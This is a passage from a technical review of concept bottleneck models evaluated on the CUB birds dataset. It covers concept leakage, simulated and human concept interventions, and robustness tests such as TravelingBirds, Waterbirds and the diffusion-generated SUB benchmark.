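Most of CUB's concepts describe one part of the bird, but standard image networks combine information from the whole image. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that let them limit how much of the image each feature depends on. It scores each concept separately at every position and keeps the highest score. In one version the features come from ResNet50, a standard network whose features each draw on most or all of the image. In the others they come from BagNet, whose features each depend on one small square. The largest square was 33 by 33 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about 2% of its area. The models learned only from class-level concept labels, and a linear classifier then predicted the species from their frozen scores.

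| What each feature covers | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the full-image scores comes from context beyond a local patch. Some of that context is legitimate evidence for the concepts, because a patch of 33 pixels cannot show a bird's size or body shape, and both are among the 112 concepts. Saralajew and colleagues also caution that changing the network may change more than the patch size.

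They note that 42.8% is close to the 37.5% from the workers' labels. The match is weak evidence, because the 42.8% model was trained on class-level labels, and perfect class-level concepts would identify every species. The same patch model supported only 25.2% when trained on per-image labels. Many explanations would fit a range wide enough to include both 25.2% and 42.8%.

Adding the species label to the 33-pixel model's training had a clearer effect. Accuracy at predicting species from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, below the accuracy of always answering "absent". The species loss had pushed the scores towards whatever distinguishes species, so they matched the concepts they are named after less well.

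### Body and wing concepts predicted from the head

The 33-pixel model still matched 90.4% of the class-level labels, compared with 82% for the workers' own answers. Its scores come from single patches, so Saralajew and colleagues could check which part of the bird produced them. For each concept, they found the highest-scoring patch and measured its distance from where CUB's workers had marked the part. They counted a hit if the patch was within about 34 pixels. They included only cases where the concept was present, the model predicted it, the worker was fairly sure and the part was visible. This left about 68,000 cases for the class-level model and 77,000 for the per-image model.

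| Part that the concept describes | Hits, class-level labels | Hits, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. Every image of a species has the same labels, so a patch that identifies the species predicts all of them, and a bird's head is especially distinctive. A model that finds a cardinal's crest and black face can assign the right belly colour without locating the belly. With per-image labels, two cardinals can have different labels, so the crest predicts belly colour less reliably and the belly itself becomes more useful.

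The hit rates are strict for large parts. CUB marks the belly as a single point, and a patch of belly 40 pixels away counts as a miss. This affects both models, so it cannot explain why one scored 0.18 and the other 0.46. The models also differed in how their training weighted the labels. The per-image model gave little weight to uncertain labels, and only a tenth of the normal weight to labels for parts that the worker had marked as not visible. The class-level model gave all labels full weight. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving hidden parts less weight, rather than from having a separate description for each bird.

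Legs and tails were almost never located, even with per-image labels. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to their small size, their position at the edge of the bird and the coarse grid of patches. The head result also held when they blurred parts of the picture. Blurring the head lowered the class-level model's scores for head concepts by 0.755, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for the matching concepts by only 0.135.

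The location test cannot be applied to CEMs because each of their features covers the whole image, but the blurring test can. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept describes, the CEM's score for that concept fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species still changed in 19.4% of cases, and a person watching the concept scores would have had little indication of why.

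Earlier studies of CUB models, reviewed by Saralajew and colleagues, had reported similar failures. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the pixels that influence a concept and found that wing pattern or leg colour could depend on the whole bird. Huang and colleagues found that, across eight image networks, most concepts of standard CBMs fail a test against the marked part positions. The audit adds a comparison that changes the labels but keeps the same network, and the result suggests that the class-level labels are one cause of the problem.

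### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that an incomplete concept list makes some leakage necessary. He calls leakage benign if it supplies the information that the concepts lack for predicting the label, and if the information about each concept stays in the separate part of the model that a person changes when correcting that concept.

He tested this on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM, which allows little leakage, reached 47.6% task accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 extra units with no assigned meaning reached 73.3%. He trained the hybrid with a penalty for predicting the wrong species when all concepts are set to their true values. It ranked photographs by concept almost as well as the CBM did (93.7% against 93.9% on the measure where 50% is chance).

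The hybrid model with the extra penalty also used the concepts much as the CBM did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. The two lists shared 4.3 of 5 units on average, close to the 4.5 shared by two separately trained copies of the CBM. Without the extra penalty, the hybrid model's list shared only 2.0 with the CBM's. He argues that critics who call leaky models less interpretable must say what measurement would show this, because the usual ones do not.

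Parisini and colleagues provide such measurements. They find that CEMs have leakage about the final label, which is by design, and also leakage between concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can be harmful, but not that it always is. Saralajew and colleagues agree with him that extra accuracy is not automatically a fault, but want to know where it comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

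CUB gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, which weakens the defence's evidence on this point. A model that recognises the species ranks photographs well on every concept in the table, whether or not it examines the relevant part of the bird, so a high concept score cannot show that the hybrid model's concepts still describe the bird. The agreement in weights also cannot show this, because it only shows that both models associate the same concepts with a species, not how either model detects them.

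The formal definition of leakage also doesn't cover the problem of predicting other body parts' concepts from the head. Leakage includes only the information about the species that a concept score contains beyond what the concept's label contains. If a model predicts "yellow belly" from the head and its score always matches the class-level label, the score contains exactly as much information about the species as the label does, so the measured leakage is zero.

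## The CUB birds dataset: what gains from correcting concepts show

Correcting a CBM's predicted concepts raises its species accuracy on CUB, and many researchers treat this as the main practical reason to prefer a CBM over an ordinary network. In most of these experiments, a program makes the corrections using the class-level labels. Koh and colleagues, who designed the procedure, called their own bird results "nonetheless still optimistic". How optimistic they are depends mainly on how much the class-level labels reveal about the species.

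### How the simulated expert corrects a bird

The 112 concepts fall into 28 groups, one for each question on CUB's original annotation form. Koh and colleagues correct a whole group at a time. For wing colour, the oracle gives the values of all the wing-colour concepts at once, as a person would by looking at the wing and naming its colour. They chose the groups in random order, so many corrections concerned features that didn't matter for the photograph, and accuracy didn't rise much until several groups had been corrected.

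A correction also has to be a number that the label predictor can use. In an independent CBM, the label predictor learned from zeros and ones, so the correction is 0 or 1. In their sequential and joint CBMs, Koh and colleagues trained it on logits, the unbounded scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. No finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so for each concept they used the 5th percentile of the logits across the training data to mean "absent" and the 95th to mean "present".

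This makes "present" a weak signal for rare concepts. The ten-species filter keeps concepts found in as few as 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. If the network ranks photographs well, the top 5% of logits for such a concept belong to those ten species, so the 95th percentile is at the bottom of their range, where the network barely detects the concept. For a concept that 20% of species have, the same percentile falls among fairly clear cases.

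Corrections helped independent CBMs more than sequential and joint ones, and Koh and colleagues suspected that the arbitrary percentiles were part of the reason. To check, they trained a joint CBM whose label predictor received probabilities instead of logits. It made more species errors than the logit version before any correction (22.4% against 19.9%) but improved more when the oracle corrected its concepts.

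The independent CBM starts 6.5 points behind the ordinary network, so the first 6.5 points it gains from corrected concepts only bring it level with a network that needs no corrections.

### Why the answers identify the species

With class-level labels, the oracle's reply to a question depends only on the species. It gives the same leg colour for a bird standing on a branch and for one of the same species sitting in water. Each reply therefore rules out every species that has a different entry for that question.

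Identifying one species out of 200 takes log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates in half. An answer shared by a fraction p of the species gives log₂(1/p) bits. The attribute list in PyTorch Concepts keeps six wing colours (brown, grey, yellow, black, white and buff). If each species has at most one of them, there are seven possible answers, counting "none of these". If all seven were equally common, each would give 2.8 bits and narrow the 200 species to about 29.

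The table continues this calculation with three more groups. It assumes that the species are spread evenly over the replies and that the groups are unrelated.

| Question | Answers that remain in the 112 concepts | Possible replies | Species left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing colour | brown, grey, yellow, black, white, buff | 7 | 29 |
| Bill shape | dagger, hooked (seabird), all-purpose, cone | 5 | 6 |
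| Size | very small, small, medium | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Bill length | same as head, shorter than head | 3 | 1 |

Real replies narrow the list more slowly. A reply that half the species share supplies only one bit, and a bird with a black back often has black wings too, so asking about the second adds little. A reply of "present" supplies more when the attribute is rare. If only 10 species have it, the reply supplies 4.3 bits, more than half of what is needed. The network has also usually narrowed the choice to a few look-alikes before anyone corrects it, and telling four sparrow species apart takes only two bits.

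A label predictor with a single layer of weights can identify the species from the corrected concepts. It can score each species by counting how many of the 112 corrected concepts match that species' row in the table. The right species scores 112, and every other species scores at most 111, as long as no two rows are identical.

The rows appear to be distinct. Saralajew and colleagues describe the class-level concept vectors as unique to each species, and Espinosa Zarlenga writes that each species has its own "concept profile". A result from Shin and colleagues independently supports this. When they corrected every concept on CUB, the species error fell to 0%. If two species had the same row, the label predictor would receive identical inputs for both and would have to misclassify one of them, leaving about 0.5% error.

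After a full correction, a standard CBM's prediction no longer depends on the photograph, because the model predicts the species only from the concept scores and the oracle has replaced them all. The error would still be 0% if every test photograph were a plain grey square. This result shows that the label predictor learned the table, but it does not measure whether the concept predictor can detect wings.

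The oracle's answers always match the species' row, but the workers who looked at CUB's photographs contradicted that row on about 20 of 112 concepts. The oracle can reasonably be defended as a shortcut for an expert with a field guide, who would identify the right species if they could see every feature. However, a birdwatcher can report only the features visible to them.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) deliberately gives every image of a species the same concept profile so that the concepts fully describe the label. It also uses a harder version of CUB that keeps a random quarter of the concept groups, like the 22-concept version in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments. With fewer concepts, there are fewer corrections to narrow down the species, and some species may become indistinguishable. But the corrected values are still the same for every image of a species, so each correction can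 also give the model information about the species.

### Which corrections work fastest

Full correction is an extreme case, since it requires a person to answer 28 questions about each bird. Shin and colleagues asked how few corrections would be enough. When they corrected individual concepts in random order, they needed 43 of the 112 to halve the species error. They needed 12 when they started with the concepts whose predicted probabilities were closest to 0.5. When they corrected concepts in groups, they needed 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 when they started with the most uncertain. They estimated from CUB's recorded times that a person needs about 0.7 seconds per concept, so 43 concepts take about 30 seconds and 12 take about 8.

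The class-level table may explain why choosing uncertain concepts works so well. If a network can't distinguish two species, its predictions will be confident for the concepts they share and uncertain for those on which their rows differ. Correcting an uncertain concept then identifies which of the two species it is, because the correct value comes from the true species' row. Shin and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but the advantage of choosing uncertain concepts disappeared when they stopped using majority voting, as expected if the explanation is right.

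The same reasoning applies to any method that lets one correction update the other concepts automatically. Such a method learns which concepts occur together, and with class-level labels those patterns are the 200 rows. After a few corrections, it can fill in the rest of the species' row. This reduces the number of questions needed on CUB, but may not do so for birds that differ from their species' row.

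### Hidden parts

Koh and colleagues knew that correcting the colour of a hidden leg would be unrealistic, and their paper describes two different remedies. In the main text, the oracle corrects only concepts that are visible in the photograph, so the model keeps its own predictions for hidden parts. In the appendix, a correction sets hidden concepts to 0, whatever the species' row contains.

The main text and the appendix describe different experiments. Under the main text's rule, a bird with hidden legs keeps a leg colour that the network must have guessed from the rest of the bird or the background. Under the appendix's rule, which sets hidden concepts to 0, the bird loses its leg colour. The value 0 is also ambiguous. As a label it means "absent", but as a logit it means a probability of 0.5, which would better describe a leg behind a branch. Shin and colleagues call setting hidden concepts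 to zero a common practice, which fits the appendix but does not settle which rule produced the curves that Koh and colleagues published.

Shin and colleagues measured the effect of setting hidden concepts to zero. They used only test photographs on which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. As they corrected more concepts and set the hidden ones to zero, the species error kept rising, to more than seven times its starting value. Without the zeroing, the error did not rise.

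Their example is a black tern whose wings are out of sight. The label predictor treats a zero for "black wing" as if the wings were another colour, which counts against black tern because black terns have black wings. Suppose the black tern's row has four concepts that another species' row lacks, and the two rows are otherwise identical. Under the match-counting rule, the black tern starts four matches ahead. Each zero on one of these concepts takes a match from the black tern and adds one to the other species, so two hidden features are enough for a tie.

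Shin and colleagues recommend leaving hidden concepts uncorrected. That avoids the damage, but it makes the corrected model harder to trust. The species' row marks the hidden wing as black, the network learned to predict black without seeing the wing, and that prediction stays in the list that a user reads as a description of the photograph.

### Black terns with white underparts

Majority voting causes a related problem when a bird is fully visible but atypical. Most of CUB's black terns have black underparts, but some have white ones. After voting, every black tern has the label "black underparts".

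Shin and colleagues examined how a CBM treats the minority of birds whose photographs show white underparts. The model could misidentify the species when it accurately predicted white underparts, but it identified the species correctly when it predicted black ones. Correcting the concepts reduced the error on these birds only by changing white underparts to black.

An intervention experiment would count this as a success because the species prediction changed from wrong to right. A birdwatcher looking at the same photograph would see white underparts and either leave the concept alone or change a mistaken "black" to "white", which could make the species prediction worse. The reported gain therefore depends on taking corrections from the class-level oracle, which can contradict what a person sees in the photograph.

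Shin and colleagues extend the example to a model that predicts a person's occupation from a photograph, with race among its concepts. If most physicians in the data are white and the labels go through majority voting, the model would classify an Asian physician correctly only if it mislabelled their race. They concede that this example is somewhat exaggerated, but the mechanism is the same one that affects the terns, and it would do more harm when the model classifies people.

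### Corrections from the workers' own answers

The workers' per-image answers can also serve as the oracle. Shin and colleagues tried this without majority voting. They trained the concept predictor on the per-image labels, added a layer to the label predictor so that it could learn more complicated rules, and then corrected concepts with the same kind of labels.

Without majority voting, correcting concepts in random order or starting with the most uncertain did not lower the species error, and overall the corrections tended to raise it. Only correcting the concepts with the largest gap between prediction and label helped, and no real user could do this because it requires knowing the labels in advance. Even then, the error fell less than with majority voting and began to rise again after about ten corrections.

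The audit by Saralajew and colleagues helps to explain the failure, although they did not run interventions. Their best classifier reached only 37.5% species accuracy from the per-image labels. A fully corrected CBM receives exactly those labels, so it should do about as well, and any CBM that scores higher before correction should get worse.

Replacing a model's concept predictions with "true" values can make the model worse. The network has learned from thousands of workers' answers, so its prediction for a wing is a kind of average over many opinions. The correction replaces that average with one worker's answer, and if that worker made a mistake, it adds an error that the model had avoided.

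This also means that using per-image labels as the oracle gives an accuracy that is too low. An experienced birdwatcher would make fewer mistakes than the workers did, and would probably get more than 37.5% of species right from the same list of questions. The class-level oracle gives 100%, which is too high. If a competent and honest person corrected every concept, accuracy must lie between 37.5% and 100%, and CUB's original labels are not enough to narrow that range much.

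Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, also compared the two kinds of oracle, but used CUB's certainty scores to turn each answer into a probability. A worker who was "probably" sure of a black wing might count as 0.7 instead of 1. One oracle gave these values for each photograph, and the other gave their averages over all photographs of a species. Correcting a CEM with the species averages led to markedly higher accuracy. The averages keep some doubt, such as a crown that is black in 58% of photographs, so the advantage of class-level answers does not depend on rounding them to yes or no.

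Their results also depended, sometimes dramatically, on the number they chose for "probably". The workers never specified a number, and they gave only one certainty score per question. A worker who hesitated between a "dagger" and a "needle" bill may have been quite sure that the bill was not a cone, but the score does not record which options were in doubt.

### CUB-S: new answers from new people

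To avoid this guesswork, Collins and colleagues collected fresh labels for part of CUB's test set and called the result CUB-S. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered all 28 questions about two photographs, giving 4,984 answers. For each question, participants ticked the options they found plausible and dragged a bar to rate how likely each one was, from 0 to 100. Someone who could not see a bird's back could spread the probability over several colours. Labels that record degrees of belief in this way are called soft labels.

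About half of the photographs in CUB-S were chosen because CBMs and CEMs both tended to misclassify them, so the results show how corrections work on hard cases rather than on an average CUB photograph. The participants had no bird training. This is a fair test on CUB, because Koh and colleagues justified correcting bird concepts by arguing that wing colour is easier to identify than species.

Collins and colleagues checked whether people's confidence matched how often they were right. Most participants did fairly well, partly because they correctly gave zero to rare options such as purple. They tended to give too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones, and they chose 0 and 100 most often. Answers also clustered at 50, probably because the interface's bars started there. Participants rarely ticked "buff", even for birds that were buff.

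This check compared people's answers with the average of CUB's original answers for the species. Someone who saw white underparts on a black tern and reported them with full confidence would count as overconfident. Collins and colleagues caution that the averages are not a definitive truth, and that some of the measured error comes from the more detailed descriptions in CUB-S. The figures are therefore better evidence of habits, such as rounding to 0 and 100, than of how often people misjudge birds.

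When several people labelled the same photograph, their answers varied significantly, especially for wing shape and wing pattern. Eye colour was easy to label. People also gave substantial probability to attributes that the ten-species filter had removed, so some of what they saw could not be used to correct the model's concepts.

To test interventions, Collins and colleagues replaced a CEM's concept scores with these soft labels. An answer of 70 for "black wing" makes the CEM mix its "present" and "absent" vectors 70 to 30. They chose questions at random and also with a policy they call Skyline. At each step, Skyline tries every remaining question with the person's recorded answer and picks the one that most raises the probability of the true species. This requires the true species as an input, so Skyline's result is roughly the best that choosing questions well could achieve.

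The CEM performed poorly with the human answers. Under Skyline, accuracy rose quickly while useful answers remained, then dropped as the policy added the rest. Some answers corrected the predicted species, while others made a correct prediction wrong. Answers about the colour of the upperparts were often among the last that Skyline chose. Training the CEM on uncertain labels recovered only part of the loss. Ordinary CBMs handled the human answers worse than CEMs did.

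Human error is one reason why honest answers can make predictions worse, and Saralajew and colleagues describe another. Suppose the score for "curved beak" depends on cues to the species elsewhere in the image. The label predictor learns to use a high score as evidence for certain species. When a person inspects the beak and corrects the score, the label predictor still uses it as evidence about the species, although the person judged only the beak. A class-level oracle hides this fault because its answer about the beak does carry information about the species.

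### People correcting a model themselves

In CUB-S, people labelled photographs without seeing a model, and a program applied their answers afterwards. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* tested people with a working CBM. Its 342 participants had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. One group worked without the model, a second saw only its predicted species, a third also saw which of the six concepts it had detected, and a fourth could also change those concepts and watch the prediction update.

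Each participant judged ten photographs, eight that the CBM got right and two that it got wrong. The researchers kept the model's accuracy on these photographs close to its test accuracy of 81.4%. They measured how often participants' final choices were right. This is a stricter test than recomputing the model's output, because a person may ignore a corrected prediction or accept a wrong one.

The study found that CBMs, and especially the ability to change concepts, can make people more accurate than when they work alone or see only a predicted label. The benefit appeared only when people found the task difficult, could identify the concepts easily and used the controls. The researchers chose unfamiliar sparrows with features that people can check objectively, so the bird task was close to a best case.

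The benefit was small in a parallel task where participants had to spot fraud in emails. People working alone were right 76% of the time, those who saw only a label 81%, and those who saw concepts 83%, whether or not they could change them. The differences among the three supported groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Seeing the concepts did help on the emails the model got wrong, where accuracy was 68%, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

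The researchers also compared accuracy after leaving out the people who could change concepts but never did. That comparison is weaker than the main one because, although the researchers assigned people to groups at random, participants chose whether to use the controls, and those who did may have been more attentive.

The sparrow task is also much easier than the one in Koh and colleagues' simulation. Choosing between two species takes one bit of information, and the researchers picked the six concepts because each points to one of the two birds. Naming one species out of 200 takes 7.6 bits and up to 28 questions, and the researchers used only six concepts partly because longer lists tire people. The study is good evidence that people can benefit from correcting a CBM's concepts when there are few options. It doesn't estimate how much of the gain on all 200 species would remain if people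 supplied the answers.

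## Test sets made from CUB: changed backgrounds and changed attributes

In CUB's test photographs, species, habitat and concept labels are correlated as they are in training. A model can therefore predict a concept from a correlated cue, such as the habitat, instead of from the attribute itself, without losing accuracy. Two test sets built from CUB make these cues conflict. TravelingBirds places each bird against a background that the model learned to associate with another species. SUB changes one of the bird's attributes, such as its crown colour, and aims to keep the rest unchanged.

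### TravelingBirds

Koh and colleagues made TravelingBirds to test whether CBMs cope better than ordinary networks when a misleading cue changes. They cut each bird out of its photograph using CUB's segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the bird, and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. They gave each species its own randomly chosen type of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes among the species for testing. In the version used by *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, for example, the yellow-headed blackbird appears in front of aircraft carriers in training and in a sauna at test time.

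The scene therefore predicts the species perfectly during training but predicts the wrong species at test time. The table compares errors on TravelingBirds with errors on ordinary CUB.

| Model | Species error, CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
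| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The ordinary network has the lowest species error on CUB and the highest on TravelingBirds, where its error is 45 points higher. The CBMs' species errors rose by 24 to 28 points, and their concept errors roughly doubled. No model relied on the scene alone, since one that did would get almost every test photograph wrong.

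### Why shared concepts help

Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage to the fact that several species share each concept. The label "yellow-headed blackbird" occurs with one type of scene, while "black wing" occurs with a different type for each black-winged species. The link between "black wing" and any one scene is therefore weak, so the concept predictor is less likely to learn it.

The ten-species filter guarantees this sharing, so every remaining concept appears in front of at least ten types of scene. Without the filter, a concept found in only one species would be correlated with one type of scene as strongly as the species name is, and training on it would not protect the model against changed backgrounds. Koh and colleagues call the study a "toy experiment" and write that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

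Even with the filter, the scene determines every concept label in the training set. An aircraft carrier in the background means the bird is a yellow-headed blackbird, and since all images of a class share the same labels, this fixes all 112 concepts. A network could learn which scenes go with each concept, but training favors this less, because the network would need to learn ten or more scenes for a concept that a single patch of feathers might reveal.

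The concept errors show that the CBMs mostly did not learn such lists. At test time, a model that followed only the scene would output the concepts of an unrelated species. Two randomly chosen species differ on up to about 36 of the 112 concepts, so its concept error would be around 30%, worse than the roughly 20% from always answering "absent". The observed error was 7%, so the concept predictions depended mostly on the bird itself.

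This doesn't show that the models looked at the wing to predict its colour. The bird's head is unchanged in the new scene, so a model that recognised the species from the head and looked up that species' labels would also resist the change. The errors on ordinary CUB fit a lookup in which confused species differ on 16 of the 112 concepts. With a species error of 48.2%, that lookup would have a concept error of 0.482 × 16/112, or 6.9%, which is also the joint CBM's concept error. This match is only suggestive, because a CBM that detects concepts would also make more species errors as its concept errors increased.

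The TravelingBirds comparison also leaves out a useful control, a network that predicts species and concepts side by side without passing one through the other. Koh and colleagues trained one on ordinary CUB, where it had the lowest species error of all their models (16.2%). The CBMs' advantage on TravelingBirds could therefore come from the extra training signal in the concept labels rather than from the bottleneck.

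### Waterbirds

TravelingBirds follows the design of Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues published in 2020. Waterbirds also consists of CUB birds pasted onto scenes from Places, but it has only two labels, waterbird and landbird, and two kinds of background, water and land. In the usual version, 95% of the training birds have the matching background. Researchers mostly report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

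Backgrounds are much less informative about the concepts in Waterbirds than in TravelingBirds. Water is associated with gulls, ducks, terns and many other birds, which differ in their wings and bills, so a concept predictor gains little from the background.

Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, measured how much information about the background reaches the concept predictions. They trained models on Waterbirds with CUB's 112 concepts, none of which describes the background, and then trained a separate classifier to tell land from water using only the models' internal representations. Chance accuracy was 50%.

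| Representation given to the classifier | Background identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Features of an ordinary network (ResNet-50) | 90.1% |
| Concept scores from CLIP | 72.8% |
| Concept predictions of a CBM trained on CUB's labels | 53.0% |

Some CBMs avoid the need for concept labels by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the web, to score how well an image matches each concept's name. Kim and colleagues suggest that CLIP may have learned that webbed feet usually come with water. They also point out that the CBM trained on CUB's labels passes on only a yes or no for each concept, while CLIP's scores vary continuously and can carry more hidden information. The two CBMs differ in both the source and the form of their concept scores, so comparing them can't show which matters more.

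Waterbirds is nevertheless a weak test of whether the concepts are right. Kim and colleagues also had LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, label the 112 concepts. LLaVA found 92% of the concepts that CUB's labels mark as present, but only 21% of the concepts it marked as present were present in those labels. About a fifth of CUB's labels are "present", so marking every concept as present would do about as well on the second measure. Yet a CBM trained on LLaVA's labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 85.0% for one trained on CUB's labels. Average accuracy fell more, from 98.4% to 83.8%. The model only has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which it can do fairly well even when many concepts are wrong.

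The choice of concepts matters, as Koh and colleagues warned. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) trained CBMs on Waterbirds with concepts for both the bird and the background. Retraining them with only the bird concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 6 to 13 points, while retraining with only the background concepts lowered it by 7 to 12. Deleting the background concepts without retraining had very uneven effects. In one model, accuracy rose by about 40 points on landbirds over water but fell by 53 on waterbirds over water. The model had relied on the background to recognise waterbirds, and its weights for the bird concepts couldn't make up for the loss.

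### Later experiments with TravelingBirds

Networks trained without concept labels have since done better on TravelingBirds than the original CBMs. *AIM* (2025) adds a branch to an image network that learns which positions in the image to keep. The branch learns from species labels alone, with a penalty that reduces the kept area to about a quarter or a third of the image. ConvNeXt-tiny, a fairly recent image network, reached 59.5% species accuracy on TravelingBirds without this branch and 77.4% with it. Koh and colleagues' best CBMs reached 51.8%. These results show that a model can resist misleading backgrounds without concept labels, but not that the labels are useless, since the networks differ in other ways too.

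The 2020 result is still used as a reference. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains a small rule-based model to imitate a CBM's label predictor. The CBM scores 51.8% on TravelingBirds, the same figure as in 2020, and the imitation scores 47.9%.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* used TravelingBirds to study concept corrections when the test images differ from the training images. Its main finding is that an unusual photograph distorts a CEM's concept vectors, so setting a concept to its true value only selects between two distorted vectors. The paper calls this leakage poisoning. Its remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a pair of vectors that are the same for every photograph and adds a part specific to the photograph, which the model shrinks when its concept prediction is uncertain.

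On a version of TravelingBirds with 22 of the 112 concepts, MixCEM was more accurate than the other models both before and after corrections. With all 22 concepts corrected, it beat IntCEM, a CEM trained specifically to respond to corrections, by more than 10 points on the reshuffled scenes. With all 112 concepts and no corrections, ProbCBM was more accurate than MixCEM. ProbCBM also represents concepts by vectors that don't depend on the photograph. The paper suggests that such vectors help because they stop information unrelated to the concepts from reaching the label predictor.

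These experiments also take their corrections from the class-level labels, so full correction of an ordinary CBM cancels the effect of any change to the images. In the same paper, an ordinary CBM scored 71.0% on clean CUB photographs and 14.4% on photographs with random black and white specks added. After full correction, it scored 98.0% on both. Full correction is more informative for CEMs, because any remaining loss of accuracy must come from information from the photograph that remains in the vectors.

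### What pasting does to the photographs

Replacing the background also changes the bird's appearance. The light on the bird no longer matches the scene, and a slightly loose mask includes a rim of the original habitat. A duck cut out of a photograph taken on water has a flat underside and no legs, but it keeps the label "grey legs". Some of the lost accuracy on TravelingBirds may therefore come from the cutting and pasting.

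Results from *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) suggest that misleading scenes don't fully explain the drop in accuracy. The paper reports species accuracy on three versions of the pasted photographs, whose names indicate random scenes, the reshuffled test scenes and a plain black background. A CEM scored 60.2%, 60.0% and 62.1% on them, compared with 79.0% on ordinary CUB. The other four existing models in the comparison also scored about the same on all three versions. A black background can't point to the wrong species, yet removing the scene recovered at most about 2 of the 19 points the CEM had lost.

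One possible explanation is that a network trained with a perfectly reliable scene behind each bird doesn't learn to recognize the bird well, so its accuracy stays low even when the background isn't misleading. Another is that cut-out birds are hard for these networks to classify on any background. Testing a network trained on ordinary photographs on the pasted birds would help to tell these explanations apart, because that network was not trained with perfectly reliable scenes.

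TravelingBirds is also deliberately extreme. Koh and colleagues describe it as more adversarial than Waterbirds, since the shuffle breaks every link between scene and species at once. Photographs from a new region would break only some of those links, so the gap of about 14 points between CBMs and the ordinary network could be much smaller in practice.

### SUB: changing one attribute of the bird

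Bader and colleagues designed SUB (Substitutions on CUB) to test whether a model that predicts "blue crown" has detected the crown's colour, a question TravelingBirds leaves open. They point out that Koh and colleagues tested their CBMs only on species from the training set, where detecting the concepts and relying on a list of each species' attributes give the same predictions. Given an image of a blue jay with a yellow crown, a model that detects the crown's colour should predict "yellow", while one that relies on the list for blue jays will predict "blue".

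CUB has no photographs of such birds, so Bader and colleagues generated them. SUB contains 38,400 images, 50 for each of 768 combinations of a species and a new attribute. The combinations use 33 species and 32 attributes. The abstract gives 45 attributes, which is the number of candidates before filtering. Only 17 of the 32 are among the 112 concepts that CBMs usually learn, so CBM scores on SUB cover about half of its attributes.

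### How two linked images produce one altered bird

The images come from FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the current image, guided by a text description, and subtracts some of it. The prompt "a blue jay with a yellow crown" usually produces a bird with a blue crown, because the blue jays in the training data have blue crowns.

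Bader and colleagues' method, Tied Diffusion Guidance, generates two images at once from two descriptions. One description names the species and the new attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. The other describes a guide bird on which the attribute is normal, such as "a bird" with a yellow crown. Both images start from the same random noise.

At every step, the model estimates the noise for each image separately. The method then replaces the two estimates with their average at points where they are similar and leaves them unchanged where they differ strongly. The averaging lets the guide bird's image move the blue jay towards a yellow crown, and the separate estimates preserve the blue jay's distinguishing features.

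The share of points that the method averages falls from 100% to zero as time t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image). The share stays at 100% until t drops below a threshold t_max, then follows ((t − t_min)/(t_max − t_min))^10 and reaches zero at t_min, which is 0.2. For colours, t_max is 0.9, so the share is about 21% at t = 0.8 and about 3% at t = 0.7. The guide image therefore influences the early steps most, and the two images finish almost independently. Bader and colleagues then discard the guide image.

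Patterns were the hardest attributes to change, and for them the method averages everything until t = 0.6, much longer than for other attributes. Changes of shape and pattern also needed a particular guide species. To give a bird a cone-shaped bill, for example, the method used a song sparrow as the guide, and the description asked for the original bird's body with a beak like the sparrow's.

### Filtering the images

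Bader and colleagues filtered heavily, in several stages:

- **Species.** They generated 20 ordinary images of each CUB species and ran a species classifier that is 88% accurate on CUB. They kept the 33 species for which it recognised all 20.
- **Attributes.** They gave a question-answering model, InternVL-2.5, the real CUB photographs with multiple-choice questions about each attribute. They kept the 45 attributes that it could identify with at least 90% accuracy.
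- **Images.** They generated 500 images for each of the 1,485 combinations. InternVL discarded those in which it did not find the new attribute, and they kept the 50 on which it was most confident. Combinations with fewer than 50 acceptable images dropped out, which left 831.
- **Human check.** Volunteers looked at 40 images per attribute and judged whether the change had worked and whether the bird had otherwise stayed the same. Attributes that fell below 90% went, as did individual combinations with poor results, which left 768.

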